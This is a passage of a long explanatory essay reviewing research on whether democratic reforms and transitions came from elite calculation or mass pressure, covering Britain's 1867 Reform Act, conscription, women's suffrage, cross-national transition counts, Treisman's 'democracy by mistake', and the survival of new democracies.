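Their model has a landed elite, a rising middle class and the masses. The masses play no active part in the basic version. The elite decide whether to share power with the middle class. If they refuse, the middle class can rebel, and both sides suffer losses if it does. The middle class's chance of winning rises with its income relative to the elite's.

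The model predicts that unequal land ownership makes democracy less likely, because it strengthens the landed elite. It also predicts that income inequality makes democracy more likely, because it usually means that industry is growing and some people outside the elite are getting rich. Ansell and Samuels report that both predictions hold in two datasets on inequality.

They illustrate the point with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It was 0.51 in Britain in 1867, when Parliament widened the vote, and 0.24 in China in 1880, where nearly everyone was poor and no such reform followed. The two countries differed in so many other ways that this comparison shows little by itself.

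It is also unclear whether this counts as an elite-led explanation. Manufacturers who cannot vote are rich, but they lack the power to make the decision themselves. If landowners give way because the manufacturers might rebel, the manufacturers have forced them to extend the vote.

In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argues that old elites' willingness to live with democracy depends on whether they have a strong party of their own. British Conservatives built local associations that could win working-class votes, so landowners who lost one election could hope to win the next. German conservatives had a weaker organisation and relied on landlords' influence over rural voters, so they had more to fear from a fair contest. But a party may become strong because of reform, since it has little reason to organise workers until they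 can vote.

### The Reform Act of 1867

The Act of 1832 had left Britain with one voter for every six or seven men. In March 1866 William Gladstone, who led the Liberals in the House of Commons, proposed a modest extension of the vote. A man in a town could vote if he occupied property with a rental value of at least £10 a year, and Gladstone wanted to lower this to £7. According to Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, Gladstone believed that the better-off workers had earned the vote by their good conduct. A group of Liberals led by Robert Lowe disagreed. Lowe told the Commons that the poorest voters were already ignorant, drunken and corrupt. That June, Liberal rebels joined the Conservatives to defeat the government by 315 votes to 304, and it resigned.

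Lord Derby then formed a Conservative government without a majority, and Benjamin Disraeli led it in the Commons. In February 1867 they took up reform themselves. Disraeli wanted to keep his party in office and to deny Gladstone a victory. Their bill offered the vote to male householders in towns. As safeguards, it gave wealthier men extra votes and required householders to pay their local taxes, called rates, in person. Many poorer tenants paid through their landlords, an arrangement known as compounding, so they would still have had no vote.

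Most of these safeguards disappeared as the bill went through Parliament, and the Act abolished compounding. It increased the electorate by about 90 per cent, so that roughly one man in three could vote. The Conservatives had passed a much wider reform than the one proposed in the Liberal bill they had helped to defeat.

Party rivalry mattered, as Llavador and Oxoby would expect. Carlisle quotes the historian K. Theodore Hoppen, who argues that Disraeli redrew constituencies to make Conservative votes count for more. But the details fit their model badly. Llavador and Oxoby class Britain as an industrial country, where their model predicts that conservatives will oppose extending the vote. Most of the men who gained it in 1867 were urban workers, while farm labourers, whom the model predicts conservatives would prefer, had to wait until 1884.

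The other elitist accounts also fit 1867 poorly. Ansell and Samuels use Britain in that year as their example, but the middle class had made its main gains in 1832. Lizzeri and Persico can point to an 1869 Act that extended the vote in town elections and increased the electorate sixfold in some cities, but they quote no one who backed the 1867 reform for that purpose. The strong Conservative party that Ziblatt's account relies on did not yet exist. Chase (2017) explains in *The Popular Movement for Parliamentary Reform in Provincial Britain during the 1860s* that working men's Conservative associations were slow to appear and that the party's national union of local associations struggled at first. Ziblatt's account may explain why Conservatives came to accept the Act, but not why they passed it.

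Meanwhile a mass movement was growing outside Parliament. On 23 July 1866 the Reform League, which wanted all men to have the vote, tried to hold a meeting in London's Hyde Park. The authorities closed the gates, and a minor riot followed. Estimates of the crowd at the League's rally in Leeds that October range from 150,000 to 400,000. By the summer of 1867 the League had at least 430 branches.

These meetings were partly threats, but their displays also answered Lowe by presenting workers as skilled and respectable. Chase describes glassworkers marching in stained-glass hats and joiners working at their benches on a moving cart. Some speakers did warn of what might follow a refusal. In April 1867, when a League deputation met Disraeli, the Leeds politician Robert Meek Carter gave him evidence about compounding and told him that if the question was not settled that year there would be "such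 an agitation as they had never known".

On 6 May the League defied a government ban and met in Hyde Park again, and the authorities did not stop it. Spencer Walpole, the home secretary, resigned. On 17 May Disraeli accepted a Liberal backbencher's amendment to end compounding. He wrote to a cabinet colleague, Gathorne Hardy, that the concession would destroy the agitation and finish off Gladstone. Supporters of both the populist and elitist accounts can cite this letter, because it gives both popular agitation and rivalry with Gladstone as reasons for the concession.

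The letter does not show that Disraeli feared revolution, since he may only have wanted to end a nuisance that helped his opponents. Chase gives the credit for the Act to working-class reformers, who asked for votes for all men but were ready to accept less. He rejects the idea that the government surrendered or that Disraeli's opportunism shaped the Act.

### Who put reform on the agenda?

Llavador and Oxoby quote the political scientist Ruth Berins Collier, who wrote that British parties competed to shape reform "once reform had been put on the agenda". This points to the main weakness of the elitist accounts, which is that they may explain why a faction chose one version of reform over another but not why Parliament was considering reform at all.

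In Britain, the timing gives some support to both sides. Governments of both parties tried to extend the vote in the late 1850s and early 1860s, when there was little agitation and the Chartist mass movement had long since faded after 1848. Gladstone introduced his bill four months before the trouble in Hyde Park. So politicians were willing to propose reform without mass protest. But all those proposals failed, and the bill that passed followed months of mass meetings.

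That pattern suggests that pressure helped turn a proposal into law, but other things had changed too. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister who had seen no need for reform, died in October 1865. Carlisle adds that war in Europe, a financial crisis and cholera made members of Parliament anxious to settle the question.

The quiet years may also be misleading. The Chartists had demanded votes for all men since 1838, and politicians who proposed smaller reforms in the 1850s had already seen a mass campaign. Many organisers in 1866 were former Chartists. A failed movement can leave behind a demand that politicians later use for their own purposes.

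Germany is a better case for the elitist account, because Collier found no working-class pressure behind Bismarck's reforms. But Bismarck took his electoral law largely from one that the Frankfurt parliament had drawn up in 1849, after the revolutions of 1848. The revolution in Germany had failed by the time he used the law against the liberals.

### Votes for soldiers

War may also give rulers a reason to extend the vote. Conscription forces men to risk their lives for little or no pay, and they may accept it more willingly if they have a say in how the state is run. A government that needs soldiers can therefore offer them the vote in exchange.

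Rulers' fear of revolt could also explain any link between conscription and reform, since mass armies give weapons and training to men who might turn on the government. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, distinguish the two explanations by when reform should happen. If rulers trade votes for service, they should extend male suffrage during a war, when service is most dangerous. If they fear armed men, the pressure should peak just after the war, when the troops come home, and should lead to other democratic reforms as well.

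The study examined 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still could not vote. In that time there were 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension was about 1.5 per cent a year, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 11.9 per cent in wartime and 2.3 per cent in peacetime. The peacetime difference between countries with and without conscription was too small to distinguish from chance.

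Conscription was not linked in this way to reforms that gave the vote only to women, who were hardly ever conscripted. It also did not make a wider transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war. Both results favour the idea that elites traded the vote for military service over the idea that they gave in to an armed threat. Przeworski had found that the size of the armed forces did not matter, but he did not measure conscription directly.

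The data include only 47 extensions, so the wartime estimate depends on few cases. Ingesson and colleagues tried several other versions of the analysis, including one that allowed for lasting differences between countries, and the wartime link remained. Their German example is weaker. They connect Bismarck's reform of 1871 with the war against France, but he had already introduced the same suffrage in northern Germany in 1867. A trade is still possible, because the 1867 reform came soon after a war with Austria, but his plan to outvote the liberals explains it at least as well.

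Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 is a clearer example. Conscription was unpopular, but the government needed conscripts for the First World War, so it gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21. Such cases support the elitist account because rulers act to meet their own needs, but the people they need have some power over them even if they never organise.

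### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is hard for most of these accounts to explain. Women were about half the adult population, so enfranchising them diluted male voters' power more than most earlier reforms. Few people expected women to start a revolution, and states did not conscript them. Movements for men's suffrage did not reliably help women win the vote. Chase reports that at one Reform League meeting in Sheffield, nobody would second Hannah Law's amendment mentioning votes for women. In May 1867 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked the Commons to include women in the Reform Act and lost by 196 votes to 73.

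In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), which compares Britain, France and the United States, the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that women gained the vote when suffragists had a strong organisation and politicians needed new votes. A party sure of winning has no reason to risk changing the electorate, but a party in a close contest may take that risk, though only if it expects women to support it. Suffragists could improve that party's chances by organising women and campaigning for its candidates.

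In Britain many Liberals feared that a law enfranchising only women with property would help the Conservatives. In 1912 the largest organisation of peaceful suffragists, the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, allied with the young Labour Party. It raised money and canvassed for Labour candidates, which threatened Liberal seats. In France the Radicals, who were strong in the Senate, feared that Catholic women would vote for parties close to the Church. After the lower house approved women's suffrage in 1919, the Senate repeatedly blocked it, and French women did not gain the vote until 1944.

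Teele argues that suffragists also made political calculations. Campaigners who expected most women to vote against their other aims had reason not to build a mass movement. Some French feminists shared the Radicals' fear of the Church, which helps explain why their movement stayed small. So a movement may be weak because of the same political divisions that made politicians reluctant to extend the vote.

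In 1918 the British Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification. Ingesson and colleagues attribute this mainly to women's part in the war effort, but many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were under 30 and still could not vote. A simple reward for service would have included them. The age limit also kept women from becoming a majority of voters, which suggests that politicians were still thinking about elections.

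On Teele's account, party leaders gave women the vote for their own advantage, but suffragists had helped to create that advantage. A strong movement could fail against a secure governing party, and a party that needed votes had little reason to turn to women if nobody could organise them.

Which of the two mattered more is harder to establish. Suffragists may have organised most where they already expected to win, in which case a strong movement would partly reflect politicians' willingness to reform. A simpler explanation for some of the American pattern is that male voters had less power to lose in states where women were a smaller share of the population. Lizzeri and Persico cite research by Lawrence Kenny, who found that women won the vote earlier in those states.

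## What do counts of democratic transitions show?

Much of the evidence so far comes from a few countries, especially Britain, and a theory that fits British reforms may fit few others. To see how often each account holds, some political scientists have examined long lists of democratic transitions, in which elected government replaces authoritarian rule, and judged what caused each one. Others have tested statistically whether a transition becomes more likely after mass protest.

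### Conflict between rich and poor

*Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2012) examines every transition from 1980 to 2000 on two widely used lists. The first, compiled by the political scientist José Antonio Cheibub and two colleagues, has 65 transitions. It classifies each country as either democratic or not, depending mainly on whether its leaders face contested elections. The second list has 57 transitions and comes from the Polity project, which scores each country from −10 to +10. A country that reached a score of 6 counted as a new democracy.

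Haggard and Kaufman set out to test theories, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which democracy comes out of a struggle over wealth. They counted a transition as "distributive" if it met two conditions. Poorer people, or parties and unions that represented them, had to threaten the rulers' position with demands at least partly about redistribution. The rulers also had to compromise or leave because repression was becoming too damaging to them, which Haggard and Kaufman usually inferred from the order of events. They deliberately wrote rules that favoured the theories, for example by allowing protesters to have other grievances too and better-off people to march beside the poor.

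By these rules, 55 per cent of the transitions on Cheibub's list and 58 per cent of those on the Polity list were distributive. In the rest, mass demands for redistribution played little or no part. Foreign powers forced some of these transitions, as when American troops removed Panama's ruler in 1989. In others, a rival faction pushed the ruler out, or the rulers allowed elections because they expected to keep their influence afterwards. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo 2016) extended the data to 2008, and the distributive share fell to 53 per cent on Cheibub's list (42 of 79 transitions) and 49 per cent on Polity's (36 of 73).

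Niger's transition in the early 1990s is classed as distributive. The country's military ruler, General Ali Saibou, agreed to hold a national conference partly because of protests against spending cuts that the International Monetary Fund had demanded. The conference took over the government and organised competitive elections. But the protesters came mainly from a union of 39,000 civil servants and a student union that represented about 6 per cent of school-age Nigeriens. Most poor people took no part, and foreign donors were also pressing the government.

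Paraguay's 1989 transition, by contrast, began with elites. General Andrés Rodríguez, second in command to the ageing dictator Alfredo Stroessner, overthrew him in a palace coup. A faction of the ruling party supported the coup because it hoped to prolong one-party rule without Stroessner. Constitutional reform and competitive elections followed, although mass protest had never seriously threatened the regime.

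Haggard and Kaufman had doubts about Niger and 16 other distributive cases on Cheibub's list. In some the protesters were fairly well off, in others they cared more about national independence than about wealth, and in others foreign pressure may have decided the outcome. Applying the rule strictly enough to exclude these cases would cut the distributive share from 55 to 29 per cent.

They also found transitions where the theories did not predict them. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson predicted that democracy would be most likely at moderate levels of inequality, because the poor have little to gain from it in an equal country and the rich have too much to lose in a very unequal one. But about 30 per cent of the transitions took place in the most unequal third of countries, and most of those involved distributive conflict.

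The 2016 dataset labels every transition that was not distributive "elite-led", including those with large crowds that had other demands or did not seem to have swayed the rulers. The counts therefore don't show that about half of all transitions happened without mass pressure. For example, the dataset lists Czechoslovakia in 1989 as elite-led, while *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) cites the same events as an example of a peaceful revolution by mass protest. The populist account does not require demands for redistribution, so it covers more cases than the distributive theories do.

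### Rulers who did not mean to democratise

In *Democracy by mistake*, Daniel Treisman (2020) covered a much longer period, starting with 316 episodes since 1800 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation. He dropped 46 that did not match any identifiable democratic reform and used more than 2,000 sources to compile short histories of the other 270.

For each episode, Treisman asked whether the evidence fitted any of five theories in which rulers choose to share power. In four of them, described in earlier chapters, rulers do so to prevent a revolution, motivate soldiers, win votes from a rival party or replace patronage with public goods. The fifth comes from the political scientist Dankwart Rustow, who argued that democracy can be a "great compromise" between groups that have fought for a long time without a winner. Treisman rated his confidence on a five-point scale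 and counted a theory only if it "probably" or "very probably" fitted.

At least one of the five explanations fitted 29 per cent of episodes on average across the eight definitions, with a range of 22 to 39 per cent. Rustow's compromise fitted most often, at 16 per cent. Preventing revolution, motivating soldiers and winning votes from rivals each fitted about 5 per cent, and replacing patronage fitted 2 per cent. Some episodes count under more than one explanation. Britain's reform of 1884, for instance, probably fits both the fear of revolution and the search for Liberal votes.

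The theories did better in the period they were designed to explain. Between 1828 and 1926, at least one of them fitted nearly half of the episodes. From 1963 onwards, only the compromise theory still explained more than a few.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits few of the episodes, even though unrest was common. Historical accounts mention popular mobilisation in 75 to 84 per cent of them, depending on the definition. But in an article for the magazine Asterisk, Treisman explains that in almost half of the cases with mobilisation the protesters overthrew the ruler, so his successors brought in democracy. In more than a fifth, people protested about something other than redistribution, such as a lost war or a rigged election. Treisman found that only 4 to 6 per cent of the episodes fitted every part of the theory. The clearest case is South Africa in 1994, where the white elite may have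 feared revolution and the settlement included redistribution.

That test is demanding because it requires redistribution to increase after the reform and the protesters to go home. A king who extended the vote because he feared revolution would fail it if his new voters then got nothing. The low figure is therefore strong evidence against the commitment mechanism but much weaker evidence against the idea that fear moved rulers to reform. Aidt and Jensen found good support for that idea in Europe.

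Treisman argues that most rulers did not choose democracy. In 74 per cent of episodes on average, they made at least one mistake that helped to bring it about while they were trying to keep power. He defines a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler a worse expected result than another available option. For example, if one action has a 20 per cent chance of saving a regime and another has a 10 per cent chance, a ruler who wants to survive and chooses the second has made a mistake, even if the regime would probably have fallen either way.

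The most common mistake, in 26 per cent of episodes, was to alienate the army or the security services. Rulers mishandled an election or referendum in 22 per cent, and in another 22 per cent they used violence that provoked more opposition. General Augusto Pinochet of Chile lost a plebiscite on his rule that he had held because he was sure he would win. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, assuming Britain would not fight. Defeat led to violent protests, split the armed forces and ended his rule.

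### Louis Philippe in 1848

One of Treisman's most detailed examples is the fall of the French king Louis Philippe in February 1848, when only about 0.5 per cent of the population could vote. Opponents who wanted more people to have the vote held political banquets, and when the government banned one, people took to the streets of Paris. Troops then shot dead several dozen protesters, and the rioting spread.

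Louis Philippe asked Adolphe Thiers to form a new government. Thiers begged him to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters, which would have raised the electorate to about 0.8 per cent of the population, according to the Asterisk article. The reformers behind the banned banquet were asking for only 1 per cent. The king refused Thiers's request because he did not want to lose his majority in parliament. After a crowd stormed the Tuileries Palace, he fled to England in disguise. A provisional government then called an election under almost universal male suffrage.

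The writer and politician Alexis de Tocqueville later recalled that the king's three closest advisers had each described the revolution as "a pure accident". Treisman agrees that it was avoidable. He argues that an early concession would have improved the monarchy's chances, though he doesn't claim it would certainly have saved it.

The king's refusal helps to explain why the monarchy fell when it did, but not why so many Parisians were ready to fight, or why the new government gave the vote to nearly all men when the reformers had asked for so little. Treisman accepts that underlying conditions such as economic development affect what follows a ruler's mistake. He argues that in poorer countries the fall of one dictator is more likely to bring another to power.

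### Is "mistake" only a judgement of hindsight?

Any ruler who loses power can look foolish afterwards. Louis Philippe could not have known that Paris would rise that week, and his ministers were as surprised as he was.

Treisman replies that, by his definition, a choice can be a mistake even if the ruler reasoned well from the information he had. He points out that people ordinarily use the word this way, as when someone says they would not have made a mistake if they had known more. He also relies on evidence from the time. Thiers proposed a concession before the king fell, and Tocqueville had warned of rising anger. Some rulers later admitted errors, including Turkey's General Kenan Evren and Mikhail Gorbachev, who listed five of his own. Treisman excluded about 7 per cent of possible mistakes because avoiding them might have required too many other changes to history. In Asterisk he adds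 that hindsight more often has the opposite effect, making whatever happened seem inevitable.

His point about ordinary usage settles what the word means, but it may also make the finding less surprising. If many of these rulers reasoned well from poor information, the finding is partly that autocrats are badly informed, rather than that they blunder. The warnings are better evidence, though rulers usually receive conflicting advice and historians are more likely to quote the advisers who turned out to be right.

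Treisman's list also counts opposite actions as mistakes. Rulers made concessions that strengthened their opponents in 10 per cent of episodes and refused concessions that would probably have helped in 13 per cent. They used too much force in 22 per cent and too little in 12 per cent. These findings are consistent, since the right response varies from case to case, but once a regime has fallen, a researcher who looks for an error can find one in almost anything the ruler did. An assistant who classified 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources also judged 12 of them to involve mistakes. This suggests that other readers would interpret the sources in much the same way, though hindsight may have biased the sources themselves.

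The study also covers only episodes that ended in democratisation. Autocrats who stay in power also start failed wars and shoot protesters, and without knowing how often they do so, nobody can say how much such mistakes raise the chance of democracy. Treisman acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim.

### Do crowds make a transition more likely?

The same problem limits what these counts can show about protest. Suppose that 80 of 100 autocracies have mass protests and 8 of them become democratic, while 2 of the 20 without mass protests do. Four-fifths of the transitions follow protests, but the chance of a transition is 10 per cent with or without them. To find out whether protest makes a transition more likely, researchers also need to look at the autocracies that survived.

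*Mass Mobilization and Regime Change* (Hellmeier and Bernhard, 2022) examined mobilisation and regime change in 170 countries and territories between 1900 and 2020. It used data from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world. Country experts rated mobilisation for democracy and for autocracy separately, because crowds also turn out to support dictators or to demand less democratic government. After mobilisation for democracy, the level of democracy tended to rise and attempted transitions were more likely to succeed. After mobilisation for autocracy, the level of democracy tended to fall and democracies were more likely to break down. Hellmeier and Bernhard later extended the data to 179 countries and territories and to 2021, and reached the same conclusions.

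A crowd is therefore not always evidence of pressure from below. Governments organise some of the rallies that support them, and the people who attend may have no demands of their own. The ratings may also be biased, because V-Dem's experts judge both the crowds and the quality of democracy. An expert who knows that a country became democratic may remember its protests as larger or more democratic than they were.

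Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) examined whether the effect of protest stayed the same from 1900 to 2019 in *Only a Moment in Time?*. They looked at campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants and counted a transition if it came during a campaign or in the two years after it. Their statistical model allowed the effect to vary from year to year and accounted for income, population and how long the country had been an autocracy.

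Dahl and colleagues found no detectable effect for most of the twentieth century. From the early 1980s, countries with such campaigns became more likely to democratise than those without, and the difference was greatest just before 2000. It then shrank, and by about 2014 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimates for the earliest decades rest on few cases, but the later pattern is fairly robust. Dahl and colleagues had to reclassify more than 20 successful campaigns from the peak period as failures before the peak noticeably flattened. Reclassifying about 10 failures as successes would have removed much of the decline after 2010.

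The transitions that Haggard and Kaufman counted all took place between 1980 and 2008, almost exactly the period when protest was most effective. A similar count for the 1950s or the 2010s might find that pressure from below mattered in a smaller share of transitions.

The reason the effect changed is less clear. Campaigns at the peak were not unusually large, and they did not involve a wider range of social groups or have more organised leadership. On average, campaigns shrank between the late 1980s and 2010, then grew again as they became less effective. The countries with protests in the 1980s and 1990s were on average poorer than other autocracies, so wealth does not explain the success either. Physical repression was also lower in the 2010s than in the 1980s.

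Dahl and colleagues think the choices open to elites are the most likely explanation. As the Cold War ended, the United States worried less that elections would bring communists to power, and autocrats lost some of their foreign support. Officials who abandoned a ruler therefore had more reason to accept elections. In Egypt in 2011, the elite abandoned President Hosni Mubarak, but many of its members did not want lasting democracy, and the army took power in 2013. The researchers present these examples as suggestive and have not tested the explanation directly.

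### When the ruler falls but the regime survives

Protest can remove a ruler without bringing democracy. Dahl and colleagues found that for most of the twentieth century, autocrats were more likely to lose office when they faced a mass campaign. After 1945, coup attempts were also more common in countries with such campaigns, although that link weakened from the 1960s and had disappeared by the mid-1990s. So before the 1980s, a campaign often gave officers or rival politicians an opportunity to replace the ruler, and the new rulers usually kept the autocracy.

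Two members of the team, Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, had examined this connection in earlier work. They and other scholars argue that protest exposes divisions inside a regime and gives its members more reason to desert. Officers may also act without a crowd, as in Paraguay in 1989, and competitive elections can follow even if the aim was to prolong one-party rule.

In other cases the rulers stay and change the system themselves. The political scientists Vilde Djuve and Carl Henrik Knutsen studied such changes in 173 countries from 1900 to 2019. As Kiflemariam and Knutsen report, the chance of a government leading a regime change in a given year was less than 2 per cent if there had been no mass campaign the year before, and between 3 and 5 per cent if there had been one. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between countries and for years in which many regimes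 changed at once.

Those percentages cover changes towards autocracy as well as democracy, including "self-coups", in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. Peaceful campaigns made both kinds of change more likely. Violent campaigns preceded only changes that did not make the country more democratic, though this result was less robust. The reason may be that violence unites the elite and gives the leader an excuse for repression.

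Djuve and Knutsen's findings make it harder to treat reform by those in power as evidence for the elitist account. Rulers may negotiate with the opposition because they have seen protests and want to avoid a revolution. But the fact that protests came before a reform doesn't prove that they caused it, since people may protest because they can already see that the regime is weakening.

### Why the results differ

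Researchers disagree partly because they count different events. Only 36 of the 65 transitions on Cheibub's list between 1980 and 2000 also appear on the Polity list. South Africa's appears only on the Polity list, and Mexico's is dated 1997 on one list and 2000 on the other. The result also depends on the threshold for democracy. When Haggard and Kaufman raised the Polity threshold from 6 to 8, the share of transitions attributed to distributive conflict fell from 58 to 42 per cent. Women's suffrage hardly figures in these counts, and Treisman avoided any definition that required it because he expected its causes to be different.

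Researchers also mean different things by "cause". Haggard and Kaufman looked for a conflict that put the rulers under pressure, while Treisman often looked for the event that set off the crisis. The table compares their findings in six countries.

| Transition | Haggard and Kaufman | Treisman |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1983 | Distributive conflict | Galtieri started a war and lost it |
| Poland, 1989 | Distributive conflict | The Communists compromised with the opposition, then did far worse than they expected in an election |
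| Romania, 1990 | Distributive conflict | Nicolae Ceaușescu let state television broadcast a rally live, and the crowd booed him |
| Turkey, 1983 | No significant mass pressure | The generals loosened their grip and opposition parties multiplied |
| Chile, 1990 | No significant mass pressure | Pinochet held a plebiscite that he expected to win |
| Paraguay, 1989 | No significant mass pressure | Stroessner angered army officers but left them in command of troops |

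In most of these cases both descriptions can be true. Argentina's defeat explains why the generals lost control in 1982, and popular pressure helps explain why they gave way to an elected government instead of replacing Galtieri with another long-serving general. A ruler's mistake can fit either the populist or the elitist account, depending on who takes advantage of it. In France in 1848 it was a crowd, and in Paraguay it was Stroessner's fellow officers.

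Often a transition needed both protest and a choice or an error by the elite. Under every definition Treisman used, popular mobilisation appeared in at least 75 per cent of episodes and mistakes in at least 67 per cent, so at least 42 per cent must have had both. If a transition would have failed without the crowd and also without the officers who changed sides, each was necessary, so the credit can't be divided into percentages.

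The 1986 transition in the Philippines is an example. President Ferdinand Marcos called an early election under American pressure, and the fraud that followed disgraced him. Large crowds gathered, members of his regime deserted him, and the United States withdrew its support. Haggard and Kaufman count this as a distributive transition, and the crowds justify that classification. But a researcher who began with the election, the defectors or the American role could classify it differently.

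## Do democracies won from below last longer?

Protests in Niger led to competitive elections in 1993, but the army seized power less than three years later. Paraguay has held competitive elections since its palace coup of 1989. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they show that the forces that create a democracy don't necessarily sustain it. The same is true of other norms, including the safety pledges that some AI companies adopted and later weakened.

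### Why survival can have different causes

A history of military rule appears to make a transition to democracy more likely but the new democracy less likely to survive. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, review research suggesting that military governments fall more easily than one-party states, because officers can return to the barracks when governing starts to divide them. But officers who have governed once also find it easier to intervene again.

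Income may also affect the survival of democracies differently from their emergence. Przeworski and his colleagues found that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed. They found no comparable effect of income on whether a dictatorship became democratic, although researchers who studied a longer period did find one.

Coups against new democracies have become rarer. In a growing share of democratic failures, an elected leader has used the powers of office to weaken courts, legislatures and opponents. A bargain that satisfies the generals may do little to restrain such a leader.

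### The case for pacts

In 1984 the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that mass popular actors had "seldom, if ever" founded democratic regimes that lasted. Much of the research of that decade attributed lasting democracy to agreements among elites.

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter gave the best-known account of pacts in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986). They define a pact as an agreement, not always public, in which a small group of leaders guarantee one another's vital interests. Officers may fear prosecution once they give up power, and property owners may fear confiscation. Because either group could wreck a new democracy, opposition leaders promise not to prosecute or confiscate, and in return the officers and owners accept elections. Rival parties may also agree to share government posts, so that losing an election does not ruin any of them.

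O'Donnell and Schmitter recognised that founding a democracy through a pact was undemocratic, because a few people decide in private what voters may not change. They did not think pacts were always necessary. They also thought a popular upsurge could push rulers further than they had meant to go.

Terry Lynn Karl went further in *Dilemmas of Democratization in Latin America* (1990). She classified transitions by whether elites or masses led them and whether they proceeded by compromise or force. She concluded that no stable democracy had yet come from a transition in which the masses gained control over the traditional ruling classes, even briefly. But she warned that a pact could freeze a democracy by protecting privileges that voters would later want to remove.

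Venezuela shows both the strength and the weakness of a pact. In 1958, after the fall of a dictator, three parties agreed to respect the coming election and to share posts whoever won it. They left out the Communists, who had helped to bring the dictator down. The system survived for four decades, while soldiers took power in much of South America. By the 1990s many Venezuelans saw the main parties as closed to outsiders, and in 1998 they elected Hugo Chávez, a former coup leader who promised to do away with the old political order.

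Haggard and Kaufman accept that mutual assurance among elites matters, but they think explanations based on it alone rely too heavily on leaders' choices. Such explanations do not show why the parties to a bargain would keep it once one of them becomes stronger. They also fit poorly with the post-communist countries. Democracy there tended to emerge where democrats were clearly stronger than the old regime and had little need to compromise with it.

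### The case for long campaigns

The sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested Huntington's claim in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018). He compared 112 new democracies in 80 countries using survival analysis, which relates how long each democracy lasted to its characteristics and accounts for those that still existed when the data ended. The longer the unarmed mobilisation before the transition, the more likely the democracy was to survive.

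Kadivar argues that a movement cannot keep going for years on crowds alone. It has to recruit members, train leaders and settle disputes, and the organisations it builds to do this outlast the dictatorship. They supply the new government with experienced people, connect it with ordinary citizens, and can mobilise against it if it abuses its power. His main case is South Africa, where unions and civic groups organised against apartheid throughout the 1980s.

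In *Popular Politics and the Path to Durable Democracy* (2022), Kadivar adds case studies of Poland, Pakistan, Egypt and Tunisia. Egypt's protesters forced out President Mubarak in 18 days, and the army took power two years later. Tunisia's uprising lasted only about a month, but its democracy survived a decade, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021. One likely reason is that Tunisia already had a powerful trade union federation, which helped broker a compromise between Islamists and their opponents in 2013. If so, a campaign's length matters mainly as a sign of how well people have organised, and some countries have strong organisations before the protests begin.

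Organisation alone was not enough, however. Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood, one of the oldest mass movements in the region, won the presidency in 2012, but it had no agreement with the army or secular parties to protect an elected government.

Long campaigns may also affect how democratic a country becomes. Kadivar, Usmani and Bradlow (2020), in *The Long March*, examined five aspects of democracy: elections, individual liberties, participation, public deliberation and equality of political influence. Countries with longer unarmed mobilisation before their transition made more progress on all five. They argue that long campaigns produce a new political elite with roots in mass organisations, which would mean that pressure from below matters partly because it changes who the elite are.

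Haggard and Kaufman reached a similar conclusion by classifying transitions instead of measuring the length of campaigns. *Transition Paths and the Quality of Democracy* (2016) is a chapter of their book *Dictators and Democrats*, which covers 78 transitions and 25 returns to authoritarian rule since 1980. According to their review, transitions that involved distributive conflict had lasting effects on the level of democracy. They take this as evidence that a weak and passive civil society is usually a greater danger than a disruptive one.

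They warn that professional campaign groups with foreign funding often have few roots in the societies they claim to represent, while groups with deeper roots may care little about democracy. They add that mobilisation can polarise a country if rival elites have not given each other assurances.

As that last warning suggests, the effects of pacts and mobilisation are hard to separate, because some countries, such as Poland and South Africa, had both a long campaign and a pact. In their 1989 compromise with the opposition, Poland's Communists reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for themselves and their allies. Researchers cannot tell from the survival of democracy in such countries whether the campaign or the pact secured it.

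### Constitutions that the old rulers leave behind

Outgoing rulers can write their side of a bargain into law. Albertus and Menaldo (2018), in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, counted 122 democratic transitions between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 per cent, the new democracy inherited a constitution written under dictatorship. The share was 70 per cent after 1950.

Such constitutions protect old rulers who cannot trust a future majority to leave them alone, which is the reverse of the commitment problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Immunity clauses can keep them out of prison, and electoral rules can give their allies more seats than their votes would earn. Some constitutions reserve seats for appointed senators, give the army a veto or ban left-wing parties. Many require more than a simple majority for any amendment, which protects the other provisions.

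Chile had most of these devices when General Pinochet left the presidency in 1990. It had appointed senators, an electoral system that favoured the right, and a constitutional court that could ban parties.

Albertus and Menaldo explain why elected politicians often leave such rules in place. Opponents may all dislike the constitution without agreeing on a replacement. A government that ignores one protection also gives other groups reason to fear for theirs. And an open breach of the constitution can serve as a signal for the army and its allies to unite, so the threat of a coup may be enough to deter reform.

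Even so, 26 of the 80 democracies eventually replaced the inherited constitution, and others amended it. Albertus and Menaldo find that the death of the former dictator raised the estimated rate of amendment or replacement by 156 per cent. They reason that the old guard then has less to protect and no longer has a figure to unite around. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a rise of about 20 per cent or a rate more than five times as high. But the deaths of caretaker leaders, who had held office for under a year, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result reflects more than the passage of time. Economic slumps made change more likely only if the former dictator was already dead.

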